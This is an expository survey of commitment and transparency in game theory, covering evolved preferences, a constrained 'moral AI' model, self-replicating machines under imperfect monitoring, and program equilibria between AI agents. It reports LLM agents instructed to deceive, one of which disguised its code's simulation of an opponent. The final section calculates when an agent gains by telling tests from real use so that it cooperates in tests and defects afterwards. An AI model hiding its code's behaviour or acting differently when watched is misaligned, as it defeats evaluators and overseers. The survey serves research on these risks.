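The experiments come closest to the Stackelberg outcome when the follower has two choices and punishing the leader is expensive, and closer to the Cournot outcome when the follower can punish at little cost. People did not clearly randomise in the way the mixed equilibria require in either case.

The players in the Berlin experiment earned about 25 marks on average (roughly €13) for a session of about an hour. Higher stakes could change play in either direction. A manager who answers to shareholders may be unwilling to give up profit to punish a rival, which would make leadership more valuable than it was for the students. But a professional with more to lose may think harder about whether a signal is wrong, which would make Bagwell's argument more relevant.

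Software makes the problem harder, because the explanations for human behavior may not apply to it. A program can take a signal at face value or calculate the probability that the signal is wrong, and it may or may not respond to unfairness. The students also knew the payoffs, the exact noise rate, and that the leader's choice was final. Someone predicting a program's behavior from a partial view of its code may have to estimate all three.

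## Dispositions that others can only partly see: from evolved preferences to constrained AI (1987 to 2026)

The anger that makes people refuse insulting offers works like a delegation contract. It commits them to a course they would reject if they calculated calmly, and it benefits them only if others know about it. Since the 1980s, economists have used this idea to explain why people care about anything besides their own gain. More recently, they have applied it to the kinds of AI that people choose to act for them.

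### A conscience that shows

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) asked whether a self-interested person would want a conscience. Blushing during a lie is embarrassing, but someone known to blush has a great advantage when others need to trust them. In Frank's model, the signs of a conscience are imperfect, so people sometimes misjudge each other.

In the earlier loan example, repayment gives each side 2, while default gives the borrower 4 and the lender loses 2. Some borrowers have a conscience and always repay, while the rest always default. A borrower's manner correctly indicates which type they are 90% of the time.

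If lenders lend only to people who look honest, honest borrowers earn 1.8 on average and dishonest ones earn 0.4. If the type that earns more becomes more common, through imitation or having more children, honesty spreads. But once more than 90% of borrowers are honest, most of those who look dishonest are actually honest. Lenders then lend to everyone, which gives dishonest borrowers 4 and honest ones 2, and dishonesty spreads again.

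The population therefore settles at 90% honest, and lenders accept about 41% of the people who look dishonest. In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium of Bagwell's example, the leader also keeps its commitment with a probability of one minus the noise rate. In the lending model, no borrower has to randomise, because differences in earnings return the share of honest borrowers to 90% whenever it drifts.

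Honesty cannot get started if fewer than 10% of borrowers are honest, because lenders then distrust even those who look honest. It also has no advantage if first impressions are wrong more than a third of the time.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, argue that this mechanism explains much of human morality. Unselfish behaviour lowers a person's payoff, but being committed to it can raise that payoff by changing what others do. The mechanism doesn't require repeated dealings or kinship. It also explains vengefulness, since a person known to reject low offers gets a larger share of a fixed sum. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that commitments can evolve even when they leave everyone worse off.

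### When preferences are visible, hidden or glimpsed

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the *indirect evolutionary approach*, a general method for studying such questions. In this approach, people act on their preferences, and their material payoffs determine which preferences become more common.

The duopoly can be read this way if some owners run their own firms and enjoy selling for its own sake. If rivals can see this taste, it works like a public bonus and raises the owner's profit, so the taste spreads. It is stable at a strength of 2.4, which equals the bonus that both owners choose in equilibrium.

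If rivals cannot see the taste, it only lowers its owner's profit and dies out, just as a secret bonus is worthless in Katz's theorem. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2001 that when preferences are hidden, every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs.

Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, found a similar pattern across this literature. Evolution favours pure self-interest only when preferences are private and people meet at random in a large population. If people know each other's preferences, self-interest is unstable in almost all games.

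The taste for selling is stable only against other tastes of the same kind. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allowed for every possible preference and found that stable outcomes must be efficient when preferences are visible. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* explains this with what the economist Arthur Robson called the "secret handshake" in 1990. Newcomers can behave like everyone else towards the existing population but cooperate when they recognise each other. In the duopoly, they would each make 4.8 units and earn the usual 11.52 against the existing owners, but make 3 units and earn 18 against each other.

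A secret handshake can work even if people rarely recognise each other. Suppose everyone in Myerson's game of friendliness and aggression is aggressive and gets 20. A few newcomers then arrive who value mutual friendliness so highly that they will risk being friendly for a small chance that the other person is friendly too. Each newcomer recognises another with probability *p* and is friendly only when that happens.

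When two newcomers recognise each other, they get 50 each. When only one recognises the other, one gets 40 and the other gets 0, which still averages 20. Newcomers therefore average 20 + 30*p*² against each other and 20 against everyone else, so they do better than the existing population however small *p* is. If the lone aggressor got 30 instead of 40, one-sided recognition would reduce the pair's total payoff by 10, and newcomers would gain only if *p* were above a quarter.

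Dekel and his co-authors found that an inefficient equilibrium may become unstable if there is any chance that players observe each other's preferences, even if each player would strictly lose by deviating alone. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this result depends on the signal being conclusive when it arrives. If signals are almost uninformative, all these strict equilibria are stable, however often people receive a signal, because a rare newcomer who receives one remains almost certain that the other person is not a newcomer.

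### Faking a disposition

In all these models, visible preferences are difficult to fake. *Recent Developments in Evolution* objects that whenever people gain from being seen to have an unselfish preference, a selfish person would gain even more by faking it. In the loan example, honesty is no longer an advantage once dishonest borrowers can pass as honest more than 45% of the time.

Frank recognised this problem. Robson and Larry Samuelson argued in 2011 that it could lead to an endless cycle in which mimics make each signal of trustworthiness useless and a new one replaces it.

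Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve along with preferences. In their model, greater cognitive sophistication is costly, but it lets people hide their preferences and intentions from less sophisticated opponents in some encounters. In the rest, people see each other's preferences. They found that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating is less than the effective cost of deception.

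For example, cheating a cooperator in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma yields 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Suppose the ability to deceive lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 per encounter. If deception works one time in five, it adds only 0.4 on average, which is less than the 0.5 lost. If it works one time in three, it adds about 0.67, and deceivers can invade.

### An AI that can only cooperate

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) study a signal that selfish people can copy only by accepting the same commitment. Two people each choose an AI to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them. A *moral AI* can only cooperate, while an *unconstrained AI* can do whatever its user prefers. Before the game, each person sees which AI the other chose.

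Their numerical example uses the payoffs of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. Some people are selfish. The others are *conditional cooperators*, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, for a total of 6. They are willing to cooperate if they think the other side is at least 50% likely to do so. Nobody can see anyone else's type, so without the moral AI, everyone defects and gets 1 if conditional cooperators make up less than half the population.

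The moral AI makes cooperation possible with fewer conditional cooperators. Suppose one of them switches to it while everyone else still uses the unconstrained AI. When this person meets another conditional cooperator, the other sees that it is safe to cooperate, and the switcher's payoff rises from 1 to 6. When this person meets someone selfish, the switcher is exploited and their payoff falls from 1 to 0. If *x* is the share of conditional cooperators, switching raises the expected payoff when 5*x* > 1 − *x*, which means *x* > 1/6.

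In general, the cutoff for adopting the moral AI is (*P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *S*), where *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff from mutual defection, *S* the payoff from cooperating against a defector, and *b* the additional satisfaction.

Below one half, only some conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI. The others keep the unconstrained AI, cooperate with people who use the moral one, and defect against everyone else. Selfish people never adopt the moral AI in this version of the model. The following payoffs leave out the additional satisfaction.

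| Share of conditional cooperators | Share of them using the moral AI | Their average material payoff | Selfish people's material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

When 40% of people are conditional cooperators, the moral AI benefits both types, but selfish people gain more because they can exploit its users. Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher material payoff becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls towards 1/6 and use of the moral AI falls towards zero. Without the moral AI, the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%, because everyone would have defected and earned the same.

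Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition may favour unconstrained AI because such AI can behave responsibly when that is useful without giving up other profitable actions. Ao and Wu reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, the constraint makes the moral AI attractive, but that AI's success gradually removes the people who want it.

The model's account of how human preferences change is not supported by evidence, and these preferences could change much more slowly than AI does. The model also leaves out an AI that must cooperate with similarly constrained opponents but can defect against others. Programs that read one another can work this way, which would protect their users from much of the exploitation.

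### Unseen constraints and leaky constraints

Ao and Wu then suppose that each person sees the other's choice of AI only with probability ρ, an observation probability like the *p* in Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's model. In the example, a conditional cooperator who adopts the moral AI now gets 6 from another conditional cooperator only if that person sees it, and otherwise gets 0. When nobody else has adopted it, the average gain is

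*x*(6ρ − 1) − (1 − *x*) = 6ρ*x* − 1.

The cutoff therefore rises from 1/6 to 1/(6ρ), or in general to (*P* − *S*)/(ρ(*R* + *b* − *S*)). If people see the AI half the time, the cutoff is 1/3.

The formula holds when ρ is greater than (*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*)/(*R* + *b* − *S*), which is 1/3 in the example. When ρ equals this threshold, the cutoff reaches one half, the share at which conditional cooperators can cooperate without any AI. With lower visibility, other equilibria may exist. Ao and Wu do not work them all out, but they show that selfish people do at least as well as conditional cooperators in all of them.

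A constraint can also be visible but leaky. Suppose the moral AI fails to bind its user with probability *f*, and opponents know *f* but cannot see when a failure happens. The cutoff becomes

(1 − *f*)(*P* − *S*)/[(1 − *f*)(*R* + *b* − *S*) + *f*(*T* − *P*)].

In the example, this formula applies when *f* is below 1/3.

| Moral AI | Cutoff for adoption |
|---|---|
| Always seen and always binding | 16.7% |
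| Seen 80% of the time | 20.8% |
| Seen 50% of the time | 33.3% |
| Always seen, fails to bind 10% of the time | 15.5% |
| Always seen, fails to bind 30% of the time | 13.0% |

When nobody sees the constraint, its user is still open to exploitation but gets no cooperation in return. When the constraint is visible but fails to bind, other conditional cooperators still cooperate, because the chance that it binds is well above one half. The user can then defect, which protects against selfish opponents. Conditional cooperators therefore find an AI whose constraint occasionally fails to bind more attractive than one whose constraint always binds.

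Lower visibility thus makes the moral AI less useful but preserves more of the conditional cooperators who would want it. A population that starts with 40% conditional cooperators ends with 33.3% if people see the AI half the time, and with 16.7% if they always see it. A leak, by contrast, keeps the moral AI in use for longer, so the share of conditional cooperators falls further.

The benefit of a leak depends on opponents knowing how often it occurs. When conditional cooperators are scarce, a user facing an unconstrained AI would like to be free to defect. If users could secretly increase the failure rate, they would, and opponents would stop trusting the moral AI.

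Existing disclosure would not settle this. Ao and Wu point to Agent2Agent, a communication protocol that requires an AI agent to publish a card describing its provider, version and capabilities, but the card does not certify what the agent cannot do.

### A right to refuse

People might avoid exploitation by refusing to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI. Ao and Wu let each side see the other's AI and then decide whether to play. If either refuses, both get a payoff, for example 0.5, that is better than being exploited but worse than mutual cooperation.

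There is then an equilibrium in which everyone, including selfish people, adopts the moral AI and refuses to play against an unconstrained one. Everyone gets 3, so conditional cooperators no longer decline. A selfish person who switched to the unconstrained AI would find no partners and get only 0.5.

But refusal can also make the decline worse. Suppose all conditional cooperators use the moral AI and refuse everyone else, while selfish people use the unconstrained AI and play among themselves. With a refusal payoff of 0.5, this is an equilibrium if conditional cooperators make up between about 8.3% and 16.7% of the population. At 10%, they average 0.75 because they refuse most of the people they meet, while selfish people average 0.95, so the share of conditional cooperators can fall even below the original cutoff. The original equilibrium, in which people accept every partner, still exists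 above the cutoff, so a right to refuse protects cooperation only if people expect selfish users to adopt the moral AI too.

### Machines that make more machines

In Ao and Wu's model, AI spreads only when people choose it, whereas Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, consider AI that copies itself. Firms use machines whose software divides their output between goods for people and new machines with the same software. In the efficient economy, each machine makes exactly one replacement, and the rest of its output goes to people. The danger is that a small error in copying the software could produce a machine that makes slightly more than one copy of itself.

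If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can stop such machines from spreading. Their price can fall to zero, which makes it unprofitable for firms to supply them with enough electricity to multiply. Even with perfect transparency, the machines would still spread if buyers paid the same price for every kind.

If buyers cannot tell machines apart, those that make extra copies get as much electricity as the others and become more common. The efficient economy is then unstable, and in the only stable equilibrium, machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

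Ely and Szentes prove that the same is true with any imperfection in monitoring. In their model, buyers see the number of copies a machine's producer made, plus a random error. In the efficient equilibrium, buyers expect every producer to make one copy, so they attribute any reading within the normal range of error to chance. Bagwell's follower dismisses a surprising signal for the same reason.

For example, suppose the error never exceeds 0.2 and its likelihood falls steadily to zero at that limit. A producer that makes 1.01 copies gives a reading outside the normal range only once in 800 readings. Even if buyers scrap all its copies whenever this happens, its line grows by almost 0.9% per generation. Some small deviation is always advantageous, as in Maggi's model of bounded errors.

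This result holds only if large errors are rare. If every error up to 0.2 were equally likely, a producer that made 1.01 copies would fall outside the normal range 2.5% of the time. Scrapping the copies in those cases would outweigh its 1% advantage.

Better monitoring also slows the invasion, although the theorem does not give its duration. In the first example, the fastest-growing machines make about 1.04 copies, and their numbers double about every 36 generations. If the errors were ten times smaller, doubling would take about 3,500 generations, so people would have much longer to notice the invasion.

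Buyers in this model judge each machine by one reading. Someone who tracked a whole line of machines could reduce the error by averaging their readings. In the first example, a typical error is about 0.08 for one reading but 0.008 for the average of 100, small enough to reveal machines that make 1.04 copies.

*The Selfish Machine* makes a broader case for this kind of oversight, arguing that even ruthless market competition need not favour selfish systems, because people can use foresight to select AI for traits such as docility and obedience. It agrees that the danger would be grave if superintelligent AI reproduced without human supervision. In Ely and Szentes's model, people still control each machine's electricity, but firms use that control only to maximise profit.

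## AI agents whose code is partly visible: how much transparency is enough (2004 to 2026)

An AI agent can be easier to inspect than a human delegate, because another program can in principle read the code that determines what it will do. Suppose two principals each submit a program to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games like this in 2004. If both principals submit the same program, which cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both programs cooperate. A principal who submits a different program instead faces defection. Tennenholtz proved more generally that, with some restrictions on the programs, players who choose independently can reach in equilibrium any payoffs available in the original game, as long as no player gets less than the lowest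 payoff the others could hold them to. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates this theorem.

Programs that cooperate only with identical copies of themselves are fragile, because two programs that implement the same idea in slightly different code will defect against each other. A program can instead search for a proof that the other will cooperate, but Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything useful about a large neural network may be impossible. Another option is to run the other program and copy what it does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that each should, with a small probability, cooperate without simulating the other, which eventually ends the chain of simulations. All these methods give each program complete access to the other.

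### When a program has a double

Real agents often know much less about each other. One may be able to send questions to another without seeing its code, or may know only which company made it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this with a *transparency map*. For each program a principal might submit, the map gives the belief that the other program receives about it, as a probability for each possible program. Under full transparency, the belief assigns 100% to the submitted program. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the principal submits.

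Undetectable deviations, which limited what Conitzer's leader could commit to, also limit the equilibria in this model. A player has them if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action, it could submit another program that looks the same to the opponent but takes that action when it receives that belief. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure-strategy equilibria of the game between programs have exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma both programs defect.

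Suppose that in some equilibrium the first program plays *a* and the second plays *b*, but *a* is not a best response to *b*. The first principal can then switch to a program that looks the same but plays a best response to *b*. The second program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *b*, and the first principal gains. This contradicts the assumption of equilibrium, so *a* must be a best response to *b*. By the same argument, *b* must be a best response to *a*. Conversely, if *a* and *b* are a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the principals can submit programs that always play them. Neither principal can gain by switching, because the other program's action is fixed.

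Katz's theorem on secret contracts has the same proof, except that Katz's opponents see nothing. In the newer theorem they may see, for example, who made the program, its general design and most of its code, but this does not help if the hidden part is enough to change the action. The newer theorem does not cover principals who choose between programs at random.

The proof also shows that transparency has to be mutual. If only one player can deviate undetected, that player must still play a best response in any pure equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, that player therefore defects, and the other player, however transparent, can do no better than defect too.

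Cooperation depends on whether opponents can distinguish the program that is supposed to cooperate from any that would defect in the same situation. Recognising only some other program doesn't help. If everyone can identify a program that always defects, but all the remaining programs look alike, cooperation still fails because a principal can replace a cooperative program with an identical-looking one that defects.

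### A threshold for cooperation

Duclaux and colleagues then ran an experiment on partial transparency. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. Principals choose from eight programs. One always cooperates, one always defects, and four base their choice on simulations of how the opponent would treat certain other programs. The last two search for proofs. One of these, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

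With full transparency, some equilibria are fully cooperative, and DupocBot has a share of at least one ninth in each of these. In 1,000 simulated populations with random starting mixes, programs that earned more became more common. All of the populations ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium.

With partial transparency, a program's belief about its opponent's identity is spread over programs similar to the real opponent. The study uses two measures of similarity. The behavioural measure counts how many of the eight programs the two being compared would treat differently. The syntactic measure counts the changes needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the code's length. The level of transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average, from 0 to 1.

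Each program also has a level of *caution*. With a caution of 0.8, for example, a program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least 80% to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it could see that opponent fully. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
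| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these thresholds. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of the behavioural measure where they cycled and both sides cooperated about 20% of the time.

DupocBot illustrates where the thresholds come from. It would cooperate with three of the eight programs, including itself. With no transparency, it treats all eight as equally likely, so it gives those three a combined probability of 37.5% and defects if its caution is 0.5. As transparency rises, a DupocBot facing another DupocBot gives more probability to DupocBot and the programs most like it. On the behavioural measure, the combined probability of the three reaches 50% at a transparency of about 0.14.

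These numbers are weak evidence of how much transparency cooperation needs in general. In this setup, a program always assigns the highest probability to its true opponent unless transparency is zero. At a transparency of 0.14, a program that meets DupocBot assigns about 31% to DupocBot and no more than about 14% to any other program. A program that acted on the most likely candidate would therefore always be right about its opponent when transparency is above zero. The thresholds measure how much transparency programs need if they add up probabilities and compare the total with their caution level.

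The principals also had to choose from a fixed list, which limited how well they could disguise a defector. Changing a single word in DupocBot makes it defect even when it finds a proof of cooperation. The changed program would be very close to DupocBot on the syntactic measure, but indistinguishable on the behavioural measure from the program that always defects.

The sharp thresholds also depend on an assumed answer to an unsolved question in logic about how long certain proofs must be. If that assumption is wrong, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but when caution is high it also appears at some lower levels of transparency and not at others.

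### An illustration: errors and disguises

A program may mistake an honest opponent for a dishonest one, or the reverse. These errors have very different effects, as a constructed example with the same payoffs shows. The example does not come from Duclaux and colleagues.

Suppose each principal submits a conditional cooperator, a program that cooperates if it identifies the other program as a conditional cooperator. Each program misidentifies the other with probability ε, and the two errors are independent. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Each program cooperates with probability 1 − ε, so each principal's expected payoff is 3(1 − ε) − (1 − ε) = 2(1 − ε).

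A principal who submits an open defector earns 3 only when the other program misreads it, for an average of 3ε. The principal therefore gains nothing by defecting openly as long as 3ε is at most 2(1 − ε), or ε is at most 0.4. A defector that looks exactly like a conditional cooperator earns 3(1 − ε), which is more than 2(1 − ε) for any ε below 1.

| Error rate | Conditional cooperator | Open defector | Identical-looking defector |
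|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 0.15 | 2.85 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Cooperation can last even when two in five readings are wrong, but not when a defector can disguise itself perfectly, even if there are no other errors. A defector gains from an imperfect disguise if it is read as a conditional cooperator more than two thirds as often as a real conditional cooperator is. With a 5% error rate, the other program has to catch at least about 37% of disguised defectors to remove that gain.

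### Why Bagwell's argument does not apply

In this example, both principals expect conditional cooperators, so any reading of "defector" must be an error. Bagwell's follower would ignore that reading, and the leader would then have no reason to keep its commitment. The programs avoid this problem because each principal fixes its program's response in advance, and that response is part of what the other program reads. A principal who changes the response therefore also changes how the other program will behave.

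The principals have no reason to ignore bad readings either. A program that always cooperated would earn at most 3(1 − ε) − 1, or 2 − 3ε. A conditional cooperator earns more, 2 − 2ε, because when it defects after a false alarm it keeps the 1 unit of payoff that it would have given up by cooperating.

A follower program that visibly always acted on its signal would also help the leader in Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's game. But the follower does better in the Cournot outcome, so its principal would not want to submit such a program. Acting on false alarms also lowers the follower's payoff, so a principal who could secretly substitute a program that ignored the signal would do so, and Bagwell's argument would apply again.

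### Seeing only how similar the other program is

A program may need little information about its opponent beyond how similar the two are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that receive only a single, possibly noisy number measuring how different they are.

In one example, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each principal chooses a threshold for its program, which cooperates if the measured difference is no greater than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

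If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate and each principal gets 3. Suppose one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. Its program now cooperates 80% of the time, because the lower threshold and the resulting gap between the programs both make it defect more. The gap also reduces the other program's cooperation to 90%. The principal gets 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 from the other program's cooperation and 0.2 from its own defection, or 2.9 in total, so it is better off leaving its threshold at 1.

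The programs can always cooperate here because the error has an upper limit. If the error instead follows a bell curve and mutual cooperation pays 2 rather than 3, a result by Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the programs can cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium. With a payoff of 3, a similar calculation implies that they can cooperate about 95% of the time. How much error cooperation can withstand therefore depends heavily on how much the programs gain from cooperating.

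The researchers also prove that, with the right measure of difference, a single number can support every outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it to. A measure that reports only "same" or "different" is enough. The theorem does not show how to build such a measure in practice. In the proof, it reports "same" only when a principal has submitted exactly the intended program, so no defector can pass. A real measure might compare training methods or code and still miss the difference between a program that cooperates and one that defects.

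Programs may also fail to find these equilibria. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation pays −1 each and mutual defection −5. In 26 runs, networks that started at random and took turns adapting to each other generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both exact copies of itself and random opponents. These networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training but less as they adapted to each other, and in 26 of these runs they settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff across all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little over half of the possible gain from cooperating.

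### Can language models read each other's programs?

Agents can cooperate conditionally only if they can work out what another agent's code will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could do this for 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

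The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. When they also replaced the other names in the code with meaningless ones, its accuracy fell to 84%. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Much more capable models now exist, so these figures probably underestimate what current models can do.

Error rates of 12% to 16% are well below the 40% that cooperation could withstand in the illustration above. But that limit applies to open defectors, and the people who wrote the library's programs were not trying to deceive a reader. The models may also have seen similar strategies in training.

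In a second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pairing played ten matches in each of ten separate runs. Between matches, each agent saw its opponent's previous code and could rewrite its own program. The programs could also read each other's current code during a match. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped.

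In a game where two players collect coins on a grid, one deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move. Its written plan called for harmless-looking function names and told the programmer never to mention simulation or looking ahead in the code. The finished program had bland names and no comments, but anyone who traced its steps could see that it simulated the opponent's reply. This disguise might fool a hurried reader, but it falls far short of making the program's behaviour indistinguishable from an honest program's.

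Overall, the deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents, although both they and the pure score-maximisers moderately exploited the cooperative agents. In a simulation of which types would spread, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while the pure score-maximisers took over in the coin game.

The experiment is weak evidence about commitment through visible code, because the agents had other ways to sustain cooperation. Their programs relied on reading the opponent's code much more in the first match than afterwards, when the agents could adapt to what had already happened. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies that respond to the opponent's past moves.

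Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that would cooperate with similar programs. The two sides wrote their programs independently, so the code did not match exactly. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. This suggests that a test for similar code is less fragile than a test for identical code, although the instructions encouraged cooperation and the game was again a repeated one.

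### Strategies written in plain language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies a one-shot game in which short written strategies replace code. One player, the dictator, can keep 60 units or split them equally with the other player. The dictator's decision may depend on the other player's written strategy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles.

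A strategy called Mirror, which shares if the other player would share with it, scored highest, at 59.1. A strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and one that always takes everything scored 40.4. Everyone taking everything is still a Nash equilibrium, because a player who meets only takers gains nothing by being willing to share.

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. This is encouraging because a strategy loses far more when others wrongly take it for a selfish one than when it wrongly shares with a selfish player. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less the more a player has, so receiving half of someone else's 60 units is worth about five times as much as a dictator loses by sharing.

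Even when the judges agreed, the texts did not always determine the answer. If two Mirrors meet, it is consistent for both to share or for both to take. The judge chose sharing. Glass suggests that this is probably what someone writing a reciprocal strategy would want, but an agent relying on the answer would need to know that the other side's interpreter would choose the same.

Clear strategies can also conflict. One of Glass's strategies punishes players who are generous to everyone, because such generosity rewards selfishness. Another punishes anyone who would take from those players. Both are generally willing to cooperate, but they take from each other. More visibility can also do harm. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by Vojtěch Kovařík and co-authors on agents that can give up some of their payoff to simulate one another. Simulation makes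 cooperation possible when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can leave the agents worse off by enabling new threats.

Glass's game leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is checking whether agents follow the strategies they publish. The judge applies the same text it reads, so nobody can publish one strategy and follow another. The close agreement between judges shows that models can interpret short, honest descriptions consistently, but not that they can tell whether a description is true.

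### What the other side has to rule out

A counterparty needs to see only enough of an agent to rule out a version that would look the same but break the commitment. For example, if a payment system can release money only after delivery, a seller can rely on it without knowing how the buyer's agent negotiates. But a seller who has read nearly all of the agent's code still cannot rely on the payment if one hidden setting can cancel it.

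Two agents may run on the same language model, one of them with secret instructions from its principal to defect. If others can see only which model an agent uses, the two agents look identical, and the theorem on undetectable deviations applies. It also applies if the hidden difference is private memory, additional training, or a principal's power to override the agent at the last moment.

The counterparty also has to know that the agent it inspected is the one it will face. In the illustration with no reading errors, a principal who can swap programs after the counterparty has read the first one earns 3 instead of 2. Swapping programs is easier than renegotiating with a human delegate, because the principal can replace a file without anyone's consent. Cryptographic fingerprints and secure hardware can help show that the running program is the one that was inspected, but they do not show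 what it will do.

Testing an agent's behaviour can help when its code is hard to interpret, but only if the agent cannot tell a test from real use. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if the other side sees only a program's responses to certain test inputs, the program can behave differently on all other inputs undetected.

The same payoffs show roughly how well an agent must distinguish tests from real use to gain by cheating. Suppose the other side tests an agent once and cooperates only if the agent cooperated in the test. The agent tries to cooperate in tests and defect in real use, and identifies each situation correctly with probability *a*. It then earns 3*a* − (1 − *a*) on average, compared with 2 for an agent that always cooperates, so it gains by cheating only if *a* is above 75%. If it must pass five tests and its guesses are independent, the threshold rises to about 93%, and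 with twenty tests to about 98%. But an agent that can always tell tests from real use earns 3 however many tests it faces.

Cooper and colleagues design some simulation-based programs that avoid this problem, because nothing available to these programs shows whether they are making the real decision or running inside another program's simulation. This is harder to arrange for an agent that handles real accounts and messages, since small details may reveal whether it is being tested.
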